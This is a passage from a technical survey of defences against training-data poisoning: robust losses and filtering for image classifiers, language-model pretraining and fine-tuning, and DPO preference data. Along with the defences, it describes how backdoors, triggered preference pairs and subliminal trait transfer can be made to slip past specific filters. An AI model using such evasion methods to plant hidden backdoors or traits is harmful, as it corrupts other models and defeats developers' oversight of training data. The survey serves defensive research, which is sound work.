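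Both older gradient-matching methods selected more corrupted examples than random selection would have. With 40% of the responses corrupted, accuracy fell by 3.2 points with LOOM, 7.4 with GradMatch and 6.9 with ordinary training.

LOOM can also reject legitimate examples that disagree with the majority. When Chen and colleagues pooled all four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to the smallest, a set of mathematics problems that made up 5% of the data. Computing a separate target for each source fixed this, but it requires the developer to know the sources.

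The swapped responses had nothing in common, while poisons with a shared purpose may have similar gradients. If the five-example batch gains a second corrupted example with gradient (0, 10), each corrupted example raises the other's score to 20, while the clean ones score 0.6. Chen and colleagues warn that near-copies can have this effect and suggest removing duplicates or leaving out whole groups. Either remedy could miss poisons that are worded differently but push the model in the same direction.

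The chance that a poison shares a batch of 128 with another poison depends on the contamination rate. It is about 12% if 0.1% of the data are poisoned, and 47% if 0.5% are. Leave-one-out matching is therefore most promising against rare poisons, but the experiment with swapped responses didn't test it against an adversary who could choose the gradients. Even a poison alone in its batch can get a good score if its gradient partly agrees with the clean ones.

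## Do robust losses stop backdoors and targeted poisons in image classifiers?

A robust loss gives the most weight to the examples that the model fits best, and in an image classifier these are often the backdoored ones. Every backdoored image contains the trigger and has the attacker's chosen label, so the trigger almost perfectly predicts that label. A network can learn this single pattern more easily than it can learn to recognise dogs, which vary in breed, pose and background.

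*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of backdoor attacks. In its simplest case, an attack's success depends on the fraction of training data poisoned multiplied by the square of the trigger's strength, so an adversary with a quarter as many poisoned examples needs a trigger twice as strong for the same success. In experiments on all four datasets, networks that learned their own features needed a weaker trigger than networks with fixed features at every poisoned fraction.

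Suppose a ten-class classifier has learned the trigger and gives a backdoored image's recorded label a probability of 0.99. It gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1 for a clean but difficult image, such as a dog half hidden behind a fence. The table shows both images' weights under truncated and Geman-McClure loss, with c = 1.

| Example | Probability of recorded label | Loss | Truncated weight | Geman-McClure weight |
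|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and difficult | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Backdoored and easy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |

No choice of c gives the clean image more weight than the backdoored one, because the weight never rises as the loss rises.

The backdoored image has little effect on the model at this point. Cross-entropy's pull, 1 − p, is 0.01 for the backdoored image and 0.9 for the clean, difficult dog image. But if the network starts to lose the backdoor and p for the backdoored image falls to 0.5, its pull rises to 0.5 and restores the backdoor, because truncated loss still gives it full weight. The dog image still has no pull under truncated loss.

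### Discarding the examples that fit best

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how quickly networks learn triggers. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks separately. For every attack, the average loss fell faster on backdoored images than on clean ones. The loss on backdoored images fell faster for stronger attacks, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data).

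A developer could instead remove the examples with the lowest loss rather than the highest. Li and colleagues found that simply filtering this way doesn't work, because some backdoored images keep a high loss and a few attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the developer filters too late in training, many clean images also have a low loss.

Anti-Backdoor Learning first widens the gap in loss between clean and backdoored images. When an example's loss falls below 0.5 (p above about 0.61), the method reverses the sign of the loss, so training pushes it back up. This holds the loss on clean images near 0.5, but the network learns the trigger so quickly that the loss on backdoored images falls well below that. The method in effect gives examples a weight of 1 above the threshold and −1 below it, which is almost the reverse of truncated loss.

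After 20 of 100 epochs, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, it minimises the average loss on the other examples minus the average loss on the isolated ones. This makes the network unlearn whatever the isolated examples have in common. A small sample can be enough because all the backdoored images link the trigger to the same class.

The table shows the average success rate, which is the share of test images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class.

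| Dataset | Attacks | Success, no defence | Success, defended | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 5 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.6% | 6.0% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

The defence was weaker against triggers that spread across the whole image. An attack that blends a second picture into each image still succeeded 16.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, perhaps because clean images can contain similar patterns. With half the dataset poisoned, four attacks succeeded between 5.0% and 27.3% of the time. With 70% poisoned, two of the four succeeded more than 60% of the time.

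Li and colleagues also tried reversing ordinary data selection, discarding low-loss examples instead of high-loss ones. Against a simple patch trigger, they removed the 20% of examples with the lowest loss and retrained the network from scratch. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 11.2%.

### When poison has the higher loss

Robust losses work best against wrong labels without a trigger. Random errors share no cue that the network could use to learn them together, so their losses tend to stay high until the network memorises each one.

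Until the network learns the trigger, a backdoored image with a changed label, such as a horse labelled as a dog, is like any other mislabelled image. How long this lasts seems to depend partly on the contamination rate. Iterative trimming stopped a backdoor in Shen and Sanghavi's test, where about 0.5% of the data was poisoned, while Li and colleagues poisoned 10%. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that one trigger, a faint noise pattern, was harder to learn than clean images at low contamination rates and easier at high ones. A developer who doesn't know the rate therefore can't tell whether the poisoned images will have high or low losses.

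Some defences are designed to keep the poison's loss high for longer. *BackdoorBench* (2024) describes one called DBD, which first trains most of the network without labels. It then trains the final classifier and uses the losses from that stage to identify poison. Because the first stage uses no labels, it doesn't train the network to connect the trigger with a class, so an example with a false label should have a high loss.

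Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, tested DBD on CIFAR-10 against eight backdoor attacks, each poisoning 5% of the data. DBD reduced the success rate of six attacks to 11% or less, but the other two still succeeded more than 96% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested the Adaptively Splitting Defense, which starts from a trusted set of ten clean images per class, so poisoned images tend to have higher losses than clean ones. With this defense, the average attack success rate was 8.8% and the highest was 34.8%.

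### Targeted poisons with correct labels

Clean-label poisons do not necessarily have the highest or lowest losses in the training set. In an attack called gradient matching, the adversary slightly alters correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient resembles that of one target image with a false label. Training on the altered images moves the network towards misclassifying the target, even though the target never appears in the training set.

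Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, examined 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 1% of the training set. When they trained a network from scratch, only about 8% of the poisons made the attack succeed, and removing those stopped it. Most images couldn't match the target's gradient because the adversary could change each pixel only slightly. When they retrained only the last layer of an existing network, about 90% of the poisons were effective because they had to match only that layer's gradient.

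Yang and colleagues came close to testing trimmed loss directly against targeted poisoning. They tried dropping the examples with the highest loss, or those the network was least confident about, at several thresholds. Both filters removed many clean images without eliminating the effective poisons, which had neither the highest loss nor the lowest confidence.

Effective poisons differed from ineffective ones in being isolated in gradient space. Each starts as a different image and moves towards the target's gradient along its own path, so during training its gradient becomes unlike those of the other examples in its class and those of the other effective poisons.

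The EPIC defence trains normally for a few epochs, then picks 10% to 30% of the examples as centres, choosing them so that every example in a class has a gradient close to some centre's. It assigns each example to its nearest centre and drops any centre that has no other example assigned to it. It repeats this every few epochs. To save computation, it compares only gradients with respect to the input of the last layer. Like a robust loss, EPIC rejects outliers, but it identifies them by the distance between gradients instead of by the loss.

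The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned in the main tests. Feature collision gives poisons nearly the same features as the target, and Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. Sleeper Agent uses gradient matching to plant a backdoor.

| Attack | What the developer trains | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
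| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | Whole network, from scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

Accuracy fell when training from scratch, which suggests that EPIC also drops useful clean images with unusual gradients. A milder setting, with 10% of the examples as centres, kept accuracy at 92.5% and still limited the success rate of gradient matching attacks to 2.3%.

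Yang and colleagues assume in principle that the attacker knows about the defence, but they tested EPIC only against attacks that weren't designed to get past it. To get past EPIC, an attacker would need several effective poisons with gradients similar enough to form a cluster. Yang and colleagues expect making these to take a lot of resources and possibly produce a less effective attack, but they leave one way of doing it, choosing the starting images carefully, to future work.

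### Gradients and local dimension

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *COLLIDER*, also look for poisoned examples among those with scattered gradients, but for backdoor attacks. They found that backdoored images had larger and more scattered gradients than clean ones at first, but the difference faded after a few epochs. This makes sense because an example that the network fits well has a small gradient whether or not it is poisoned.

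COLLIDER therefore adds a second measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an example. The local dimension is 2 if doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours, and 3 if it gives eight times as many. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an attack moves an image away from the clean images of its class, into a region of higher dimension, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this. At each epoch, COLLIDER trains on a subset whose gradients represent the dataset well and whose members have low local dimension.

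In the experiments, the attacks poisoned 10% of the target class. COLLIDER kept 30% of the data for the two attacks on CIFAR-10 and 40% for the third attack, on photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, changed label | 100% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 80.7% |
| Patch, correct label | 100% | 5.2% | 92.5% | 82.1% |
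| Stripes, correct label | 77.4% | 6.2% | 95.8% | 89.7% |

The method was unreliable when it used gradients alone. Without the second measure, the first attack's success rate averaged 74.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34.6 percentage points. The full method was much more consistent, but it greatly reduced accuracy and protected less well as the contamination rate rose.

### Following the loss throughout training

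Alex and colleagues found that images with triggers do not consistently have a higher or lower loss than clean images. On CIFAR-10, networks learned some triggers faster than clean images and others more slowly. One attack's images had a higher loss than clean images until the tenth epoch and a lower loss after that.

The BaDLoss defence looks for any unusual pattern in how an example's loss changes during training. It records the loss of every example, including 250 trusted clean ones, after each epoch of a short training run. It then scores each example by how far its sequence of losses lies from the 50 most similar trusted sequences. It discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

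Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss with several attacks in the same dataset, because more than one attacker could target a large collection of web images. On CIFAR-10 they used seven attacks, each with between 25 and 1,500 images.

| Dataset | Total poisoned | Average success before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 8% | 81.1% | 8.0% | 91.8% | 88.4% |
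| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | About 10% | 89.2% | 10.3% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | About 9% | 72.8% | 19.2% | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.28% | 88.6% | 15.6% | 58.0% | 54.5% |

These averages include some failures. An attack that adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images still succeeded 33.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 53.2% on Imagenette.

In the same study, Anti-Backdoor Learning left the average attack success rate at 63.9% when all seven attacks were present, possibly because the attack that the network learns fastest can fill the lowest places in the loss ranking and leave the others undetected. It also failed against single attacks, with an average success rate of 81.3%, compared with 79.2% for no defence and 4.0% for BaDLoss. Li and colleagues had reported 7.7% for Anti-Backdoor Learning. The contamination rates probably explain part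 of this gap, since Alex and colleagues poisoned at most 3% of CIFAR-10 with any one attack. They also changed the method, discarding the lowest-loss 15% and retraining, because the original unlearning step was unstable in their tests.

BaDLoss has to discard far more data than is poisoned. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 8% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate was 60.2% when BaDLoss discarded 20% of the data, 33.3% when it discarded 30% and 11.4% when it discarded 40%. At least four fifths of the examples it discarded at the 40% setting were clean.

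BaDLoss removes a larger share of clean images from rare classes than from common ones. In the traffic-sign dataset, it rejected 95.1% of the poisoned images, but also 25.5% of the clean images in the most common tenth of classes and 52.5% in the rarest tenth. Alex and colleagues suggest including a minimum number of trusted examples from every class, but they didn't test this.

### Keeping the examples the network finds uncertain

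Zhao and Wressnegger look for a subset of difficult, informative examples, whereas a robust loss usually favors easy ones. They expect this subset to exclude most of the poison because the network learns poisoned examples easily.

They first tried existing scores based on the loss or on prediction errors. The best of these, EL2N, adds up the distance between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label over many epochs. Training on the examples with the highest scores reduced the success rate of the blended-picture attack to 2–6%. But EL2N failed against WaNet, which slightly warps each image, because too many poisoned images remained in the subset.

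Their own score uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the network is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_C log p_C)

Here p₁ to p_C are the probabilities of the C classes. Unlike a loss, entropy doesn't depend on the recorded label. If the network is confident that an image labelled "dog" shows a horse, the loss is high but the entropy is low, so this method would tend to discard the image along with those whose trigger the network has learned.

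A single entropy measurement was unreliable, especially late in training, when the network is confident about most images. The defence therefore adds up each image's entropy over 40 epochs, after a ten-epoch warm-up. In each epoch, it also trains the network to be less confident about images with above-average entropy, which widens the gap between them and the poisoned images. It then trains a new network on the images with the highest total entropy, about 55% of CIFAR-10.

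The table compares this defence with three others against the eight attacks. Without a defence, all eight succeeded at least 95% of the time.

| Defence | Average success | Worst success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At least 95% | – | 94.4% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 25.6% | 62.4% | 88.6% |
| DBD | 28.7% | 99.8% | 92.5% |
| Adaptively Splitting Defense | 8.8% | 34.8% | 93.2% |
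| Cumulative entropy | 1.8% | 5.7% | 94.4% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning's results varied greatly between runs. Against WaNet, its success rate averaged 60.0% with a standard deviation of 48.8 points, so it must have worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others. Even with no poisoned examples to defend against, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 83.4%, whereas Li and colleagues had found a drop of less than one point. Cumulative entropy left accuracy on clean data unchanged.

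With only 1% of the data poisoned, the network learned the triggers more slowly and slightly more poison entered the subset, but attack success rates stayed below 5%. All eight attacks were backdoors, so these results don't show whether cumulative entropy would stop targeted poisons that have no trigger for the network to learn.

### Attacks that slow the learning of the trigger

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence must assume something about the attack. Several defences here assume that the network learns the trigger unusually quickly, so an obvious response for an attacker is to make the trigger harder to learn.

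Zhao and Wressnegger tried several attacks of this kind against their own defence. The most damaging one made the connection between the trigger and the target class less consistent, which weakened the defence but also weakened the backdoor. In a mild form, the attack succeeded between 66% and 99% of the time without the defence, depending on the type of trigger, and between 1% and 14% of the time with it. In its strongest form, it succeeded between 33% and 79% of the time without the defence and between 9% and 30% with it.

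If the attacker slows the network's learning of the trigger too much, the images with changed labels keep a high loss, and a trimmed loss can remove them. To avoid filters at both ends of the ranking, the attacker has to make the poison's loss fall about as fast as that of clean images. Alex and colleagues accept that such an attack would defeat BaDLoss, but consider it impractical because the attacker would have to train many models to design it. But training many models is not much of an obstacle when the classifiers are small. Zhao and Wressnegger trained theirs on CIFAR-10 in about an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

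A more serious obstacle is that the attacker can't control the developer's training run. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a defence that adds a small side branch to the network to absorb easily learned triggers early in training. An attacker who knew about the defence designed triggers that the side branch would learn slowly. In the attacker's own training run, the backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time in the main network and only 55.6% in the side branch. But when the developer trained a new network on the poisoned data, the side branch still absorbed the poison first.

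## Do robust losses protect language models?

An image classifier makes one prediction for each training image, but a language model makes one for every token in a document. An adversary may care about only a few of those predictions. A document's loss is the average cross-entropy of its tokens, and its perplexity is the exponential of that average. Developers have used three quantities as the residual: the loss under the model in training, the perplexity under a separate reference model, and the gap between two models' losses.

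### Dropping the text that fits worst

Loss truncation, a trimmed loss for text generation, uses the first of these. After some ordinary training, the developer drops the examples with the highest loss, up to a fixed fraction of the data. The aim was to stop models from imitating training answers that contain invented facts. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) reports that it raised the score on one generation task from 0.64 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference texts. The gain on news summaries was small.

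Perplexity filtering uses a reference model to score every document before training and discards those the model predicts poorly. This works well against gibberish. If an adversary fills a document with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, no model can predict them, and the loss on each token stays near log 200,000, or 12.2, however long training lasts.

Fluent poison is much harder to find this way. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 3, and an adversary replaces 20 of them with a false claim whose tokens have an average loss of 6. The document's average loss rises only to 3.06. A developer could instead truncate the loss token by token, which would catch the false claim at first. But facts the model hasn't learned yet also have a high loss, so a tight cutoff would keep the model from learning those too.

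Real pretraining filters also accept or reject whole pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated an adversary who posts short comments on other people's websites, then ran the pages through the rules, language detector and quality classifier of a public pretraining pipeline. These filters kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. They removed most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

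Tests on fine-tuning data give similar results. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the written-out reasoning in training examples. A perplexity threshold strict enough to catch 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, so discarding examples at random would have worked slightly better. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tests a filter called ONION, which deletes individual words that raise a text's perplexity. An attack whose trigger was the emotional tone of the whole text still succeeded 100% of the time on a question-classification task, because the trigger did not depend on any single word.

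Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested perplexity and training loss. They fine-tuned two small models for three tasks, and training directly on the poisoned data produced backdoors that succeeded between 91.7% and 100% of the time. The table shows how often a randomly chosen poisoned example scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A useless filter would give 50%, and a perfect one 100%.

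| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Poison has higher perplexity | Poison has higher loss after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 41% | 2.9% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusing requests | 92.4 | 34.8 | 8.4% | 0.0% |

After two epochs, the models fit nearly every poisoned example better than nearly every clean one. The poisoned examples in a task share a trigger and a target answer, and the models learned this pattern quickly, as image classifiers do. A trimmed loss would have kept almost all the poisoned examples and discarded clean data.

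Wu and colleagues point out that doing the opposite, discarding the text with the lowest loss, might help. For two of the tasks, this would have separated the poison almost perfectly. But this filter alone would keep gibberish, which has a very high loss.

### Comparing two models' losses

A high loss can mean that a text is worthless or that the model still has something to learn from it. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) introduces a score that tries to separate the two:

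score = (loss under the model in training) − (loss under a reference model)

The reference model learns from a separate holdout set. Text that the current model has already learned has a low loss under both models, and noise has a high loss under both, so neither scores well. Text scores highest when the reference model predicts it easily and the current model doesn't yet. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) applies the method to pretraining and uses a small proxy model to reduce computation. *Rho-1* (2024) selects individual tokens instead of whole documents.

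The numbers below are invented to show how the score treats a planted answer.

| Text | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gibberish | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0 |
| Useful and new | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Planted answer, clean reference | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Planted answer, poisoned reference | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

With a clean reference model, the planted answer looks like noise and gets a low score. This is an advantage over an ordinary robust loss, because the score doesn't depend on a model that is learning from the poison. The method works best when it selects single tokens rather than whole documents. If 20 planted tokens score 0.1 and the document's other 480 tokens score 1.5, the document still averages 1.44, and the method selects it.

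If the reference model has learned the poison, the planted answer scores higher than any useful text, so the developer trains on it first. The score falls only after the model being trained has learned the answer, and by then the backdoor is in place.

How likely this is depends on where the holdout set comes from. A random 1% of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents contains two or three of them, probably too few to plant a backdoor in the reference model. But developers often prefer to train the reference model on a small, respected source, and an adversary can target that source. A developer who downloads someone else's reference model also has to trust the data it was trained on.

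### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computing, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained some of the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half or twice as many tokens per parameter instead. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated each combination with three random seeds.

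The attack was meant to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is already noticeable. At 13 billion parameters, they made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

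Such a small contamination rate makes many of the results in earlier sections hard to use. A developer who trims the worst-fitting 1% of 260 billion tokens discards about 6,000 times as much text as the adversary planted, and may still miss the poison. Some guarantees tighten as the contamination rate falls. Jagielski and colleagues' bound for trimmed regression, for example, allows the error on most clean examples to grow by a factor of n/(n − p), which here would be 1.0000016. But a model could meet a bound like that and still have a working backdoor, because the bound doesn't cover inputs that contain the trigger.

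A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents leaves two or three if there were 250 to begin with, but 250 if there were 25,000. A defence against this kind of attack needs to limit the number of poisoned documents that survive, and a fixed removal rate doesn't do that.

The experiment is limited as evidence about defences because Souly and colleagues didn't filter the data, and their poison was gibberish, the easiest kind for a perplexity filter to remove. In Graf and colleagues' tests, having a model rewrite the documents also removed gibberish, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived. Souly and colleagues' backdoors were also simple, and they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that follows pretraining. Graf and colleagues did test this for planted preferences between companies, and found that fine-tuning on clean data left about 40% of the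 effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million.

An attack's success also depends on factors other than the number of poisoned documents. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) found that success ranged from 3% to 80% with that number fixed, depending on which examples the adversary poisoned. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that success rose steadily with model size between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

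The percentage of poisoned data is still a good guide to overall damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with a much larger share of corrupted text and found that perplexity on clean text increased roughly in proportion to a power of the poisoned fraction. They explain this using a regression model that they could solve exactly, in which a higher cutoff preserves more of what the model learns from rare clean examples but also gives each poisoned example more influence. Choosing the cutoff of a robust loss involves the same tradeoff.

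### What a wrong preference label does

After pretraining, developers often train a model on human preferences. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. These labels are unreliable. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that more than 25% of the labels in one widely used dataset are inconsistent. Robust losses are well suited to this problem because a wrong label trains the model to prefer the worse response.

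The standard method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. For a prompt with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, let

g = β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]

where β is a positive constant. The margin g is positive if training has shifted the model towards the preferred response. The loss is

−log σ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)), with σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

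Differentiating with respect to g gives −e^(−g)/(1 + e^(−g)), which equals −σ(−g). Each pair therefore pushes its own margin upwards with strength σ(−g).

Suppose the model has correctly learned to prefer one response, by a margin of G. If the label is correct, g = G and the pair pulls with strength σ(−G). If someone has swapped the label, g = −G and the pull is σ(G), which is e^G times as strong. At G = 4, a mislabelled pair therefore pulls about 55 times as hard as a correct one. As the model improves, a larger share of its remaining training signal comes from wrong labels. The pull of a mislabelled pair never exceeds 1, but it doesn't fall as G grows, so DPO behaves like Huber loss.

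Several variants correct for this using an assumed rate of wrong labels, c. Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − c, which changes the pull to σ(−g) − c. A badly mislabelled pair still pulls with strength close to 1 − c. Another variant, rDPO, rescales the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. This adds c/(1 − 2c) to every pull, so a single mislabelled pair has more influence than under DPO, and the method relies on correct labels elsewhere to offset it. Relying on those labels is reasonable when the flips come from careless annotators, but not when an adversary puts them all on one topic.

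*ROPO* (2024) contains a theorem like the one for symmetric losses in classification. The model that minimizes one of the paper's loss terms stays the same if random flips affect less than half the labels. But that model predicts every preference with 100% probability, even where only 51% of people prefer one response to the other.

### A preference loss that redescends

Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa and colleagues propose, multiplies the pull by a power of the probability that the model gives to the label:

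σ(g)^γ · σ(−g)

If the label contradicts a confident model, σ(g) is close to zero and the pair has almost no influence. The table compares the two losses with γ = 2, the value used in most of the experiments. Only the comparison between correct and swapped labels matters, because the learning rate can make up for the overall scale.

| Model's margin G | DPO, correct label | DPO, swapped label | Hölder-DPO, correct label | Hölder-DPO, swapped label |
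|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.144 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |

At γ = 2, a mislabelled pair has e^(−G) times the pull of a correct one, exactly the reverse of DPO.

Fujisawa and colleagues say that no earlier version of DPO redescends, but at least one, Dr. DPO, seems to. Differentiating their formula for Dr. DPO gives a pull proportional to σ(g)^(1/β′) · σ(−g), where β′ is a positive constant. This pull also falls to zero for badly fitting pairs.

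Hölder-DPO can also help find the bad labels. If training has ignored the mislabelled pairs, the model fits only the clean share of the data, and the developer can estimate the size of that share from the model's probabilities. The developer then flags a number of pairs equal to the estimated remainder, starting with those whose labels have the lowest probability under the model. This method assumes that a good model gives swapped labels a probability close to zero, which is false for close calls, where either label is plausible.

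In the first experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs and swapping between 10% and 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO scored higher than the other methods at every rate. Its estimate of the error rate was accurate up to 20% but too low at higher rates. With 40% of the labels swapped, it estimated 24%, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were mislabelled, so it found about 55% of the bad labels. Removing the flagged pairs would still leave about 24% of the rest mislabelled. Setting γ to 6 raised the estimate to 41% and the share of bad labels found to about 86%, but a developer would need to know the true rate to choose that value.

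The advantage was smaller with larger models. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the reference answer after training on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels swapped.

| Method | 8-billion-parameter model | 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

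Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without swapping any labels. It estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, in line with earlier reports, and removing the flagged pairs improved every training method they tried. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. Many of the flagged pairs came from harmful prompts where both responses gave the requested information instead of refusing. Neither label is really right for such a pair, but discarding many such pairs leaves the model with fewer examples of harmful requests.

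All the planted errors in these experiments were random. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the theory behind such methods covers the trained model or the training process but doesn't establish which comparisons are wrong.

An obvious way for an adversary to get around a redescending preference loss is to put a trigger in the poisoned pairs. At the start of training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so g is 0 for every pair, and clean and poisoned pairs have equal weight. If the errors are random, the model starts to learn the correct labels because they outnumber the errors on similar prompts. But suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs contain a trigger and all 100 prefer the harmful response. No clean pair contains the trigger, so none directly opposes them. The model starts to prefer the harmful response when it sees the trigger, the weights of the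 poisoned pairs rise at first, and the method eventually ranks their labels among the most reliable in the dataset.

Poisoned preferences may have less effect on what a model writes than poisoned fine-tuning examples do. When Wu and colleagues put their backdoors into preference data and trained with ordinary DPO, the models learned the poisoned preferences, but the attacks succeeded on at most 30% of new prompts.

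### Poison made of ordinary examples

Some poisoned datasets contain no bad examples for a robust loss to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues reproduced and examined it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

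The trait affects which numbers the teacher picks when several are about equally likely. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), teachers told to love large animals tended to choose higher numbers at such points, and those told to love small, slow animals tended to choose lower ones. Suppose a neutral model picks the higher of two numbers 50% of the time and the teacher picks it 55% of the time. Both choices have a loss of 0.69 under the neutral model. Neither stands out, so dropping the examples with the highest loss doesn't remove the bias, which is visible only across many choices.

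The original effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, a common way to save memory, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction placed before each conversation. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The rate before training was about 9%.

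*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier version. Teacher models wrote short, ordinary answers to general questions while instructed to favour a person, country or religion, and the researchers removed every answer with a detectable reference to the favoured subject. The preference still passed to student models, even those from other model families. A filtering model that knew exactly how the attack worked found at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. GPT-4.1 trained on the data left by that filter named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 64% of answers, compared with 80% when a random tenth of the data was deleted instead.

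Draganov and colleagues didn't test a robust loss, but one would have had little chance of working in their main experiments, because every example was poisoned and there was no clean majority to fit. When they mixed in clean data, the attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, which wasn't true of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data is therefore a partial defence against this attack.

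Preference data can carry hidden traits too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that only chooses which existing pairs to keep. Training on the chosen pairs gives the model the intended trait, and the effect transfers to other models. The method changes no labels, so even a perfect detector of swapped labels would miss the manipulation.

### When filtering stops paying

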